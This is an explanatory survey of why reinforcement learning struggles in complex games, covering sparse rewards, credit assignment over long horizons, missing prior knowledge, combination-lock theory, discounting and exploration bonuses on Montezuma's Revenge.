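# Sparse rewards and long horizons as limits of reinforcement learning in complex games

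## Reinforcement learning, and three things that make a game hard for it

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial, error and reward. The program plays without being shown the right moves, and a training procedure makes the actions that led to points more likely. Researchers have long tested RL on games because games have scores and losing does no harm. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained the same neural network design on seven Atari 2600 games, using only the screen image and the score. It beat all earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three.

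The same family of methods does badly on other games. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of keys, ladders and locked doors, standard agents usually score no points. In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, early RL agents learned little beyond the opening stages. Such games are hard for RL because rewards are rare, actions have delayed consequences, and the rules make sense only to a player who already knows something about the world. These three properties often occur together, so it is easy to attribute an agent's failure to the wrong one.

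### The training loop

Reinforcement learning (RL) divides the world into an agent, the program that learns, and an environment, here the game. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a screen image or a line of text, and chooses an action, such as a button press. The game then returns a new observation and a reward, a number that is usually the change in score and very often zero. An episode is one play of the game from start to end. The horizon is the length of an episode in steps, though researchers also use the word for the number of steps between an action and the reward it leads to. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, usually a neural network that takes in the observation and outputs a probability for each possible action.

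The observation may leave out information that matters, a problem researchers call partial observability. A locked door looks the same whether the key is in the next room or on another floor, and a player who has forgotten where the key was cannot find out from the screen. Even Atari games have this problem in a mild form, which is why Mnih and colleagues gave their network the last four frames instead of one.

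The agent's goal is to earn as much as possible over the whole episode. Most methods express this as the discounted return, the sum of all rewards from the present step *t* to the last step *T*, with later rewards counting for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

Here *r* is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number just below 1. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard example. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away shrinks to about 1/e, or 37%, of its size, and one 1,000 steps away shrinks to about 1/23,000. As a rule of thumb, the agent looks ahead 1/(1 − γ) steps, or some small multiple of that. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues) puts a typical expert win in NetHack at tens of thousands of turns,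 so at γ = 0.99 the win is worth practically nothing to an agent in the first room.

Setting γ to exactly 1 would remove this short-sightedness, but it would make judgements of each action very noisy, because every later reward would count fully, including rewards unrelated to that action.

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state if it keeps following its current policy. The value of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action in a given state and follows the policy afterward.

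### How an agent improves, and how it explores

DQN, the method of Mnih and colleagues, learns action values. For each button, the network estimates the return from pressing it, and the agent mostly presses the button with the highest estimate. To improve an estimate, the training program adds the reward received to γ times the network's highest estimate for the next screen, then moves the old estimate slightly towards the sum. As a result, once the agent has reached a treasure, the estimate for the step before it rises, later the estimate for the step before that, and so on back towards the start.

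Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), adjusts the policy directly. Several copies of the agent play for a fixed number of steps. Each action then gets an "advantage", the amount by which things went better or worse than a learned value estimate predicted. Training raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. To prevent large swings in the policy, the objective stops rewarding a change once an action's probability has moved by about a fifth from its old level. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that this clipping limits the incentive for a larger change but does not forbid one. On seven simulated robot tasks, with a score of 0 for the untrained policy and 1 for the best result, Schulman and colleagues measured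 an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without.

Both methods learn only from what the agent does, so the agent has to try new things, which it does mostly by chance. DQN picks a random button some of the time. Mnih and colleagues began with 100% random actions and lowered the share to 10% over the first million frames. PPO draws its actions from the policy's own probabilities, and an "entropy bonus" in the objective favours policies that spread their probability more evenly across actions. The policy tends to become less random as training proceeds, because each update favours rewards that the agent has already found. This can leave it stuck in a local optimum, according to *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a page of OpenAI's teaching guide.

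Random exploration works well in Pong, where random paddle movements hit the ball now and then. It works badly in games where scoring the first point requires a long series of correct moves. If no reward ever arrives, DQN's estimates all settle at zero and PPO finds no action better than any other, however much data the network gets.

### Three difficulties in one locked door

Suppose the first room of a game contains a key. A dozen more rooms follow, full of other things to do, and the last has a locked door with a treasure behind it. Most people pick up the key without thinking, but the game poses three separate difficulties for an RL agent, and small changes to the game can isolate each one.

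A **sparse reward** is one that almost no sequence of actions earns, so the agent learns nothing from most episodes. Moving the door next to the start and fitting it with ten levers that open it only in one order isolates this difficulty. The game now lasts ten moves and the treasure follows the last lever at once, yet random pulling almost never finds the order. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) formally measures sparsity by how much knowing the agent's action in a given state improves a forecast of the return. If the improvement is close to zero under every policy, the reward is sparse.

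**A long horizon** makes it hard to work out which earlier actions caused a later reward, a problem called credit assignment. If the key is placed where the agent stumbles on it in half of all games, treasure becomes common, so sparse rewards are no longer the difficulty. But hundreds of steps lie between the key and the door, and the agent has to discover which of them mattered.

Researchers have built this version as a test called Key-to-Door. *Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment* (2021) uses a layout in which the agent has 15 steps to fetch a key, 90 steps to collect apples for small, irregular rewards, and 15 steps to open a door for 10 points. Hung and colleagues ran a three-dimensional version with 30 seconds of apple-picking in the middle. At 15 frames per second that is 450 steps, enough for γ = 0.99 to shrink the reward at the door to about 1%. Standard agents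 learned to collect apples but did not reliably pick up the key. A plain agent with γ = 1 did learn to do so when the reward from apples varied little from game to game, but it got steadily worse as the variation grew, because the variation more easily masked the effect of the door's fixed reward.

Two experiments suggest that these agents would have struggled even if they had found the key more often, so the problem is not just sparse reward under another name. In *Decision Transformer* (2021), agents did no exploring and learned only from recorded games of random moves, some of them successful. A method that passes value backwards step by step, as DQN does, still did poorly, while methods that used the outcomes of whole games learned to succeed. In *Contrastive Retrospection*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2022) gave PPO a strong exploration bonus, meaning extra reward for reaching unfamiliar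 states. PPO solved a task with one key and one door, but its performance collapsed as they added more keys. They also note that PPO masters many ordinary Atari games but fails when the same games delay their rewards.

Credit assignment also differs from memory. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL* (2023) defines a task's credit assignment length, roughly, as the number of steps one must look ahead before the best action yields more reward than any other. In a task from Hung and colleagues, the agent saw a coloured square, picked apples for 30 seconds and then had to choose the matching square. It had to remember the colour throughout, but the reward came moments after the choice, and an agent with a suitable memory solved the task with γ = 0.96, which corresponds to looking ahead about 25 steps.

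**Missing prior knowledge** means that the agent lacks what a person knows before the first move, such as that keys open doors, ladders can be climbed and spikes hurt. A simple game can isolate this difficulty. Twelve keys of different colours hang beside a door, only the key that matches the door's colour fits, and the colours change every game. A random choice works one time in twelve and is rewarded immediately. A person tries the matching key first, but an agent without prior knowledge has to play many games to learn the rule.

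In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much such knowledge helps players. They built a platform game with a key, a door and no instructions, and paid 120 people to play each version. With normal graphics, players finished in 1.8 minutes on average, and nearly all went to the key before the door. When plain coloured blocks replaced the objects, players took 4.3 minutes, and only 42 of the 120 reached the key first. With every visual clue disguised, players needed 20 minutes and died about 40 times.

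The full game was too hard for RL agents of the time, so Dubey and colleagues tested an agent with an exploration bonus on a smaller game. Disguising the objects, their meaning or the places where one could walk and climb made no significant difference to the agent, because it had no prior knowledge of them. It needed nearly twice as many steps only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. On a similar small game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the agent about 4 million. Prior knowledge can also mislead people, as in a game with a princess in plain view and rewards in hidden places. People walked straight to the princess, and an agent that moved at random earned almost four times as much as they did.

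In real games the three difficulties make one another worse. A person who knows what keys are for does not search at random, so they may easily find a reward that is sparse for an RL agent. Rare success and poor credit assignment are also hard to tell apart by score, since both leave it flat. Pignatelli and colleagues suggest checking the agent's experience and attributing the problem to credit assignment if there are enough successes but the agent still does not improve. How many successes are enough is an open question and depends on the method. On Montezuma's Revenge, which researchers usually treat as a pure exploration problem, Sun and colleagues added a procedure to PPO that compares successful and failed games and identifies the steps where they differ. The agent then needed as few as two successful episodes to learn to earn the first reward.

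### Why Go and chess are easier in this respect

In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in Go and chess, even though a game can run to hundreds of moves and the only reward is the result at the end. It started from the rules and learned by playing against itself. This method, called self-play, had an early success in backgammon with the program TD-Gammon. Mnih and colleagues recount that first attempts to repeat that success in chess and Go went less well, and that many researchers thought TD-Gammon had succeeded because the dice rolls helped it explore.

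Self-play makes the final reward more informative. An agent that plays its equal wins about half the time, so each result carries about one bit of information, the most a win-or-lose result can carry on average. If an agent wins only one game in a million, the average result carries about 0.00002 bits. Both agents are rewarded only at the end of a game, but only the second agent's reward is sparse in the sense that matters for learning. Because the opponent in self-play improves with the agent, the results stay informative throughout training.

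The long horizon is also less of a problem in chess, because the rules are simple to program. This gives the agent a perfect simulator, in which it can try out moves and replies before choosing one. AlphaZero used this search to make a better-informed choice of move in every position, and its network trained on those choices as well as on the final result, so it got detailed feedback at each move. Chess also requires little prior knowledge, because nothing outside the board affects the game.

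NetHack has none of these advantages. Its monsters do not get weaker for beginners, who lose almost every game. Much of the dungeon is hidden, and the agent has no simulator for testing risky moves. The game also uses procedural generation, building new levels for every episode, so the agent cannot rely on memorizing a winning sequence of moves and must learn rules that hold in dungeons it has never seen.

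### Help from outside the game

Researchers can help an agent in several ways instead of waiting for it to find rewards on its own. One is imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy the actions in recorded games. Küttler and colleagues point to a public archive of more than five million human NetHack games, which is unusually good material for this method. Imitation gets an agent past the first reward without any search, but it requires recordings of skilled players.

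Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards by hand, for instance a point for picking up the key. The best way to collect these points may not be the best way to play. For example, an agent that gets a point for every pick-up may drop the key and pick it up again forever. Sun and colleagues use a known remedy, which bases the added reward on the change in a measure of progress, so that losing progress subtracts about as many points as gaining it added. Rewards of this form provably leave the best policy unchanged, but someone still has to know what counts as progress.

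A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and used for many tasks, such as a language model trained on much of the internet. It starts a game with prior knowledge that an RL agent lacks, because its training text includes many sentences about keys and doors and, in NetHack's case, players' guides. To play, a language model needs a harness, which is software that shows it the game, keeps its memory between moves and carries out the actions it chooses. The same model can get very different results with different harnesses.

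Such a model still faces the problem of assigning credit when RL trains it further. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys work up to July 2026 on language models that act over 10 to more than 100 turns and typically learn from one reward at the end. Common training methods give every word in the episode the same share of credit or blame, so one wrong move on turn 3 causes dozens of correct moves after it to receive the same penalty. Zhang estimates that over 100 turns, the signal for any single action is roughly a hundred times weaker relative to the noise than when the model gives a single answer.

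## A toy problem with one winning sequence of moves

In one toy game, a player chooses among four moves at each of 20 steps. Only one sequence of 20 moves opens a lock and earns a reward of 1, and every other sequence earns nothing. Theorists call this game a combination lock, and *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces it back at least to work by Koenig and Simmons. Like the door with ten levers, it isolates rare reward from the other two difficulties, and simple arithmetic is enough to calculate the effect of rare reward.

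### Counting the tries

The game has 20 steps with four possible moves at each, which gives 4^20, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sequences. Only one wins, so an agent that moves at random wins about once in 1.1 trillion episodes. At a million steps per second, the first win would take about 250 days on average. With ten more steps in the game, it would take about a million years.

Neither DQN nor PPO has anything to learn from until the first win. *Curious Explorer* (2021) uses a similar chain, in which one of four moves leads a step forward and the other three lead a step back. It rates a chain of depth 5 as very easy and one of depth 20 as hard.

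If the game gives a reward after every fifth right move, the agent needs about 4^5 = 1,024 tries to find each group of five moves. The total is about 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 tries instead of 1.1 trillion, because the tries for the four groups add up rather than multiply.

This sum holds only if the agent repeats what it has learned without error. An agent that makes 10% of its moves at random, as DQN does, gets each learned step right 92.5% of the time (a random move is still right one time in four). On the 20-step lock this roughly doubles the total, to about 8,100 tries. On a 200-step lock with a reward every five steps, the agent gets through the first 195 steps only about once in 4 million tries, so learning the last five moves alone takes about 4 billion. With perfect repetition, the whole lock would take about 41,000.

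Intermediate rewards can also lead to a worse solution. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (2021) analyses subgoals that an agent can reach only once per episode, so it cannot collect the same reward forever. Rewarding these subgoals greatly reduces the computation needed to find a path to the goal, but when there are several paths, the agent may not find the shortest one. With only the final reward, it does find the shortest path but needs much more computation.

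### The worst case, and why most games are easier

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, turned the lock into a general theorem about deterministic games, in which the same move in the same situation always has the same result. Let *A* be the number of moves, *T* the number of steps in an episode, and *N* the number of game steps an algorithm needs for at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. One algorithm solves every such game with

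$$N \le T\left\lceil \frac{A^T}{2} \right\rceil$$

and for any algorithm at all there is some game with

$$N \ge T\left(\left\lceil \frac{A^T}{2} \right\rceil - 1\right).$$

An algorithm that tries all the sequences in random order without repeating any has an even chance of winning after trying half of them, which gives the upper limit. For the lower limit, consider the 1.1 trillion possible locks that differ only in their winning sequence. A failed episode rules out only one of them, whatever algorithm the agent uses. An even chance of opening the 20-step lock therefore takes about 550 billion episodes.

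For most real games this bound is far too pessimistic. Laidlaw and colleagues tested PPO and DQN on the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, where the bound is about 10^25 steps. Both algorithms solved this shortened game in under 1.5 million steps.

To find out what makes such games easier, they assembled 155 deterministic games: 67 from Atari, 55 levels from Procgen (a set of games with generated levels) and 33 small grid worlds from MiniGrid. They shortened many of them to between 10 and 200 steps and had a program list every state, which let them compute exact values. They then calculated the average return that follows each action if all later moves are random, and counted the games in which it would be optimal to pick the action with the highest average. They compared the answer with PPO's results after 5 million steps of training.

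| Picking the best action by random-play values | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Is optimal | 80 games | 24 games |
| Is not optimal | 15 games | 36 games |

The shortcut works in 104 of the 155 games. PPO solved 80 of those (77%) and 15 of the other 51 (29%). Much of PPO's success on these benchmarks therefore comes in games where random play is enough to indicate the right moves.

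The 24 failures in the top row have a different explanation, which is how rarely random play opens the lock. After the right first move, random play wins about once in 275 billion episodes, and after a wrong one it never wins. The right move has the highest value, but no agent could play enough episodes to detect the difference.

The effective horizon takes this cost into account. Laidlaw and colleagues define it through a simple algorithm called GORP, which settles one step of the game at a time. At each step GORP tries every possible sequence of the next *k* moves, finishes each one with random play *m* times, and keeps the first move of the sequence with the best average. The effective horizon *H* is the smallest value of

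$$k + \log_A m$$

for which GORP has at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. The algorithm then needs *T*²*A*^*H* game steps, so *H* replaces the full length of the game in the exponent. For the lock, *H* is about 20, the whole game. For the Freeway excerpt it is at most 10.2 out of 50.

The effective horizon also distinguishes rare reward from late reward. In a modified lock, each correct move before the first mistake earns one point, but the points are given only at the end. The reward arrives as late as before, but a quarter of random episodes now earn something. Random play earns 1.33 points on average after a correct first move and nothing after a wrong one. GORP can therefore find the correct move at each of the 20 positions with certainty by trying each of the four moves once, which takes 80 episodes and makes the effective horizon 1.

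In the 155 games, estimates based on the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed and 0.74 with the number DQN needed. For the worst-case bound, the correlations were 0.24 and 0.15. The effective-horizon estimates were still crude, typically off by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN, but the worst-case bound was off by a factor of tens of billions.

Calculating the measure usually requires a complete map of the game, which nobody has for NetHack. The measure also ignores generalization, the ability to reuse in one situation what worked in a similar one. It predicted the benefit of reward shaping less well, with correlations of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. An older measure, which counts how many steps ahead an agent must consider, did better for DQN, at 0.70. Laidlaw and colleagues also ran GORP itself on full-length versions of seven Atari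 games, for which they could not compute the measure. GORP beat both PPO and DQN on two games and at least one of them on three more.

### Why some theorems find long horizons harmless

Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) proved a seemingly opposite result in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* for tabular problems, in which the game has a limited list of states and the agent learns about each one separately. They scaled rewards so that no episode earns more than 1 in total, and counted how many episodes an algorithm needs to come close to the best policy. Jiang and Agarwal had conjectured in 2018 that this number must grow at least in proportion to some power of the horizon, but Wang and colleagues refuted this with an algorithm that needs a number of episodes growing only with the logarithm of the horizon.

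Their algorithm starts with a long list of candidate policies, at least one of which is nearly optimal whatever the game turns out to be. It then evaluates all of them on shared data. If one policy has already tried a move in some state, the recorded result can replace a new trial when another policy makes the same move there. The number of episodes depends on the logarithm of the list's length, so it barely grows with the horizon.

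*Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021) removed even the logarithmic dependence on the horizon, but its bound grows exponentially with the number of states. If the agent can start from any state it chooses, as in a simulator, the bound grows only polynomially.

These results are compatible with the worst-case theorem because they are stated in terms of the number of states, and the lock can have few states or very many. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, Foster and Rakhlin (2023) describe a lock with few states. The right move leads to the next position in a chain, and a wrong move leads to a dead end that the agent can recognize, as if the lock clicked after each right move. With 20 steps, this lock has 22 states.

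An agent that explores at random ignores the clicks and still has to guess all 20 moves correctly in a single episode. Foster and Rakhlin show that with two possible moves at each step, it needs on the order of 2^*H* episodes, where *H* is the length of the game.

An agent can also explore strategically by remembering what it has tried and seeking out what it hasn't. It goes to the furthest position it knows and tries an untested move there, so it never needs to repeat a mistake. Laidlaw and colleagues cite a bound for one such method, R-MAX, of the number of states times the number of available moves times the length of the game. For the clicking lock, that is 22 × 4 × 20 = 1,760 steps, or 88 episodes. Foster and Rakhlin prove a similar guarantee for games that involve chance, using an algorithm that adds a bonus to the value of rarely tried moves.

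Strategic exploration does not need a reward. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that treats reaching each state as a temporary goal, saves the policies that got there, and then plays a mixture of them to collect data. From those data it can compute a nearly optimal policy for any reward function specified afterwards. Its guarantee is worse than the one for a known reward by about a factor of the number of states.

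The locks in the proof of the worst-case theorem are silent, meaning that every sequence of moves leads to its own state and no state reveals whether the moves so far were right. A silent 20-step lock has about 1.5 trillion states, so an algorithm whose requirements grow polynomially with the number of states is impractical. A large number of states does not always make a game hard, though. Random play easily solves the lock that counts points even when that lock is silent, while the guarantees for methods that visit every state are too weak to be useful.

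| 20-step lock with four moves | States | Random exploration | Strategic exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks after each right move, one reward at the end | 22 | about 1.1 trillion episodes | at most 88 episodes |
| Silent, one reward at the end | 1.5 trillion | about 1.1 trillion episodes | about 550 billion for an even chance |
| Silent, one point per right move, paid at the end | 1.5 trillion | 80 episodes with GORP | guarantee of about 6 trillion episodes |

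The theorem of Wang and colleagues is also weaker in practice than it sounds. A longer clicking lock has more states, so the number of episodes in their formula still grows with the horizon. For the 20-step version, with an allowed shortfall of 0.5 and the unspecified constant set to 1, the formula gives about 3 trillion episodes, more than random play needs. Its advantage appears only on longer locks. Going from 20 to 40 steps makes the formula's result about 50 times larger, while random play needs about a trillion times as many episodes.

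The guarantees for strategic exploration do not apply to PPO and DQN, which explore mostly at random. Large games like NetHack, unlike the clicking lock, also have so many states that an agent hardly ever sees the same one twice. A record of visited states is then nearly useless unless the agent has a way to judge which states are alike. Exploration bonuses for large games, such as those tried on Montezuma's Revenge, are attempts to provide one.

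### Rare targets and late rewards

The point-counting lock suggests that a late reward does little harm if it is common. In *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) reach a similar conclusion for a different kind of problem by solving the equations that describe learning. Their agent chases a target. At the start of an episode it receives information about where the target is heading, then commits to a whole series of velocities. It earns a reward only if it ends close to the target, minus a small penalty for effort. A smaller target makes the reward rarer, and more steps spread the credit for success over more actions.

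In this model, learning time grows exponentially with the square of the distance between the agent's initial end point and the target. Learning takes roughly a thousand times longer if that distance is five times the effective width of the target instead of three. Learning time also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the agent moves. The number of steps does not affect how long the agent takes to start hitting the target. It only adds a later, comparatively short phase in which the agent straightens its path to save effort.

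Vastola and Rajan also find two ways to avoid the exponential slowdown with distance. If the agent varies its actions widely while it is far from the target and less as it gets closer, learning time grows with the cube of the distance, so going from three widths to five takes only about five times as long. The agent can also avoid the slowdown without a planned schedule. When the target's movement varies a lot from episode to episode, the agent's errors at first grow in a way that makes it hit the target more often. Even with the best schedule, learning time still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

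The encouraging result about late rewards depends on some strong assumptions. In the model, the agent's moves have no effect on what it sees later, its policy is linear, and it learns separate parameters for each time step. Vastola and Rajan acknowledge all three limits. They also assume so many episodes and such small updates that random variation averages out completely. In the Key-to-Door experiments, however, random variation in the apple rewards hid the value of the key. Only the sum of the velocities matters in the chasing task, so no single early action decides the outcome the way picking up the key does in Key-to-Door. The model is good evidence that rare rewards alone can slow learning exponentially, but much weaker evidence that late rewards are harmless in games.

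### What discounting does to a distant reward

These theorems all assume that a reward is worth the same whenever it arrives, but most practical agents discount later rewards. Discounting hardly matters on the 20-step lock. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first right move is still worth 0.99^19, or about 0.83, once the agent has learned the rest. Over 1,000 steps, the same factor shrinks a reward to about 1/23,000 of its size, so a treasure that far away would have to be worth about 23,000 to compete with an apple worth 1 that the agent can take immediately.

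| Discount factor | Reward of 1 after 20 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.00004 | 2 × 10^−44 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.9999 | 0.998 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

In a game with only one reward, discounting does not change which policy is best, since 0.00004 is still more than zero. Discounting causes problems when nearby rewards outweigh the distant one, or when small errors in the network's value estimates are larger than the distant reward's discounted value.

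A discount factor closer to 1 does not always work better, however. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) trained simple agents on grid worlds with ten discount factors from 0.5 to 1. They described each factor by its effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is unrelated to Laidlaw and colleagues' measure of the same name. One task was to collect 40 items that lay in two clusters. A horizon of about 16 steps worked best when the clusters were tight, and about 32 when the items were more scattered. The best discount factor also rose when each cluster had fewer items.

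An episode of this task could last 5,000 steps, but the best horizon was a tiny fraction of that and seems to have depended on the distance to the next reward. Results on two other tasks are consistent with this. When the agent had to reach a single goal worth 40 points while avoiding lava, horizons from 32 to 512 steps worked well, but training without discounting did not. When it had to fetch a large, distant reward before it vanished and then collect small rewards in four rooms, a horizon of 128 steps was best.

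Samiei and colleagues also trained an agent that learns how to weight several discount factors. It earned between 36 and 40 points across the three tasks, but on the four-room task it favoured poorer horizons in five runs. The experiments used small grids that the agent could see in full, with five or ten runs per setting, so the exact horizons probably do not carry over to larger games. They do show that no single discount factor suits every task.

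### How much a pretrained policy shortens the search

An agent need not start from random play. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies how to begin from an existing policy, and uses a combination lock with two possible moves at each step to show what goes wrong when an agent starts from scratch. Suppose that on the 20-step lock with four possible moves at each step, a pretrained policy picks the right move 80% of the time. It wins with probability 0.8^20, or about once in 87 tries. RL then has successes to learn from, and progress accelerates as wins become more frequent. If training raises the accuracy per step to 90%, the agent wins about once in eight tries.

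The same 80% policy wins a 200-step game fewer than once in 10^19 tries. To win once in 87 tries, it would need a 97.8% chance of choosing the right move at each step. Milestones and an accurate policy together reduce the number of tries far more than either does alone. If the 80% policy gets a reward after every 20 right moves and repeats what it has learned perfectly, it needs only about 870 tries to learn all 200 steps.

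Average accuracy can be a misleading measure of how useful a policy is. A policy that picks the right move 99% of the time on 19 of the 20 steps, but only once in 10,000 tries on the remaining step, is right 94% of the time on average. It wins only about once in 12,000 tries, far less often than the policy that is right 80% of the time on every step.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, give a measure that takes such blind spots into account. They study language models that receive a prompt *x*, produce a response *y* and get a reward for it. The coverage coefficient compares the best policy π* with the pretrained model π_ref:

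$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio, over all responses, of a response's probability under the best policy to its probability under the pretrained model. It is roughly the number of responses one has to draw from the model to get a good one by chance. If a whole sequence of moves on the lock counts as one response, the coefficient is about 87 for the 80% policy, about 12,000 for the policy with a blind spot, and 1.1 trillion for random play. A pretrained model helps the search to the extent that it lowers this number.

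Foster and colleagues then prove that no algorithm of the kind they study can avoid this cost. Such an algorithm can draw responses from the pretrained model and from adjusted versions of it, and can ask for rewards on the responses it has drawn. Unless it asks for a number of rewards equal to at least an eighth of all possible responses, the number of draws it needs is, up to a constant and under mild conditions, at least

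$$\min\left\{C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\}.$$

Here *R*_max is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the pretrained model. The second term appears because the penalty makes extremely unlikely responses not worth pursuing, which caps the coefficient. The proof uses a problem with one good response hidden among many. An algorithm has to search for a long time, either by blindly trying adjusted versions of the model until one favours the hidden response or by sampling from the original model until that response appears.

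The bound concerns computation, and the number of rewards an algorithm needs can be much smaller. Known methods that explore deliberately need few rewards even when coverage is poor, but nobody knows how to run them efficiently. SpannerSampling, an algorithm from Foster and colleagues, draws many responses and checks the reward only when a response differs enough from earlier ones. It needs few rewards, and its running time is polynomial in the coverage coefficient. This is useful when responses are easy to generate but hard to check. In most games the agent has to play a sequence of moves to learn its reward, so the saving is smaller.

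The measure has two further weaknesses for games. Its formula contains the best policy, so nobody can calculate the coefficient for an unsolved game. The theorem also covers a simplified class of models that answer a prompt once, whereas a game responds to every move, often unpredictably.

Foster and colleagues show that exploring step by step can take much less sampling than drawing whole responses. Under additional assumptions, the amount of sampling depends on the coverage of single steps. For the 80% policy on the lock, the coefficient is 1/0.8 = 1.25 for a single step, compared with about 87 for all 20 steps multiplied together. The learner must be able to return to an earlier point in a response and continue from there. This is easy with text, but in a game it depends on whether the agent can save its position and reload it.

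## Montezuma's Revenge and bonuses for exploring

The record of tried moves that quickly opens the clicking lock helps little in Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 Atari game, because moving even one pixel to the left produces a new screen image. Between 2016 and 2021, the game was the standard test for exploration methods that don't need a complete list of states, and the best scores rose from near zero to more than a million.

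### The first room and the rest of the level

The player's character starts on a ledge near the top of a room, with a key visible on the left and a locked door on each side. To reach the key, the character has to climb down a ladder, jump to a hanging rope and from there to a ledge on the right, climb down a second ladder, cross the floor past a rolling skull, climb a third ladder and jump. The character loses a life if it falls too far or touches the skull, and no move before the key earns a reward. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses only this room as a test, gives rewards of 100 points for the key and 300 for opening a door. The character has to go back up to reach the doors.

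DQN received an image of the whole room, but it could not learn that a key was worth points until the agent had touched one. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) reports that most published agents averaged close to zero on Montezuma's Revenge and never saw most of its first level.

Rare reward is only part of the explanation. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent moving at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million. DQN typically trained for 200 million frames, or 50 million actions, in which a random agent would reach the key on the order of a hundred times. DQN acts at random only a small part of the time, so it probably found fewer keys, but it also learned little from those it found. Later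 agents with no special exploration method reliably reached about 2,500 points.

The rest of the level also requires planning. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), the level is a triangle of 24 rooms, some of them dark without a torch, and a player has to visit at least 15 to finish it. There are four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once, and the last room is behind two locked doors. The player therefore has to save two keys for the end instead of using them on doors that would give points immediately.

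### Pseudo-counts

In small problems, theorists reward an agent for visiting rare states with a bonus proportional to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of earlier visits to the state. In a video game, *N* is nearly always zero, so the bonus is the same everywhere. Bellemare and colleagues replaced *N* with an estimate that also rises when the agent visits similar screens.

Their method trains a simple model that assigns a probability to each screen, based on all the screens the agent has seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of screen *x* before the agent sees it again, and ρ′ the probability just after the model has learned from one more sighting. If the model were simply counting, ρ would equal *N̂*/*n̂*, where *N̂* is the number of sightings of *x* and *n̂* the number of all screens, and ρ′ would equal (*N̂* + 1)/(*n̂* + 1). Solving these two equations gives the pseudo-count:

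$$\hat N(x) = \frac{\rho(x)\,\bigl(1-\rho'(x)\bigr)}{\rho'(x)-\rho(x)}$$

For example, if one more sighting raises a screen's probability from 0.0010 to 0.0011, its pseudo-count is about 10. A familiar screen barely changes the model, so its pseudo-count is high. The agent then receives, on top of the game's reward, a bonus of

$$\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{\hat N(x)+0.01}}.$$

A completely new screen earns 0.5, and a screen with a pseudo-count of 10 earns about 0.016.

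Bellemare and colleagues tested their pseudo-count on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and then grew with the number of crossings, even though the cars were in different places each time. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, but for an exploration bonus it mainly matters that they rank states in the right order.

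Within 50 million frames, a version of DQN with this bonus learned to travel reliably through 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. One run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames, though Burda and colleagues later listed the method's score as 3,700 in a comparison. Bellemare and colleagues also blended DQN's step-by-step value estimates with the return the agent actually received over the episode, which carries a late reward back to early actions much faster. This blending improved results with and without the bonus, which suggests that credit assignment was part of DQN's difficulty.

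### Random network distillation and the noisy TV

Another way to measure novelty is to train a network to predict the next screen from the current screen and action, and to reward the agent for the network's errors. An agent with this bonus seeks out events that the network cannot yet predict. The method fails if something in the game is inherently unpredictable. In a thought experiment called the noisy TV, an agent that finds a television showing static can stand in front of it forever, because the network can never predict the next image and the agent keeps earning the bonus.

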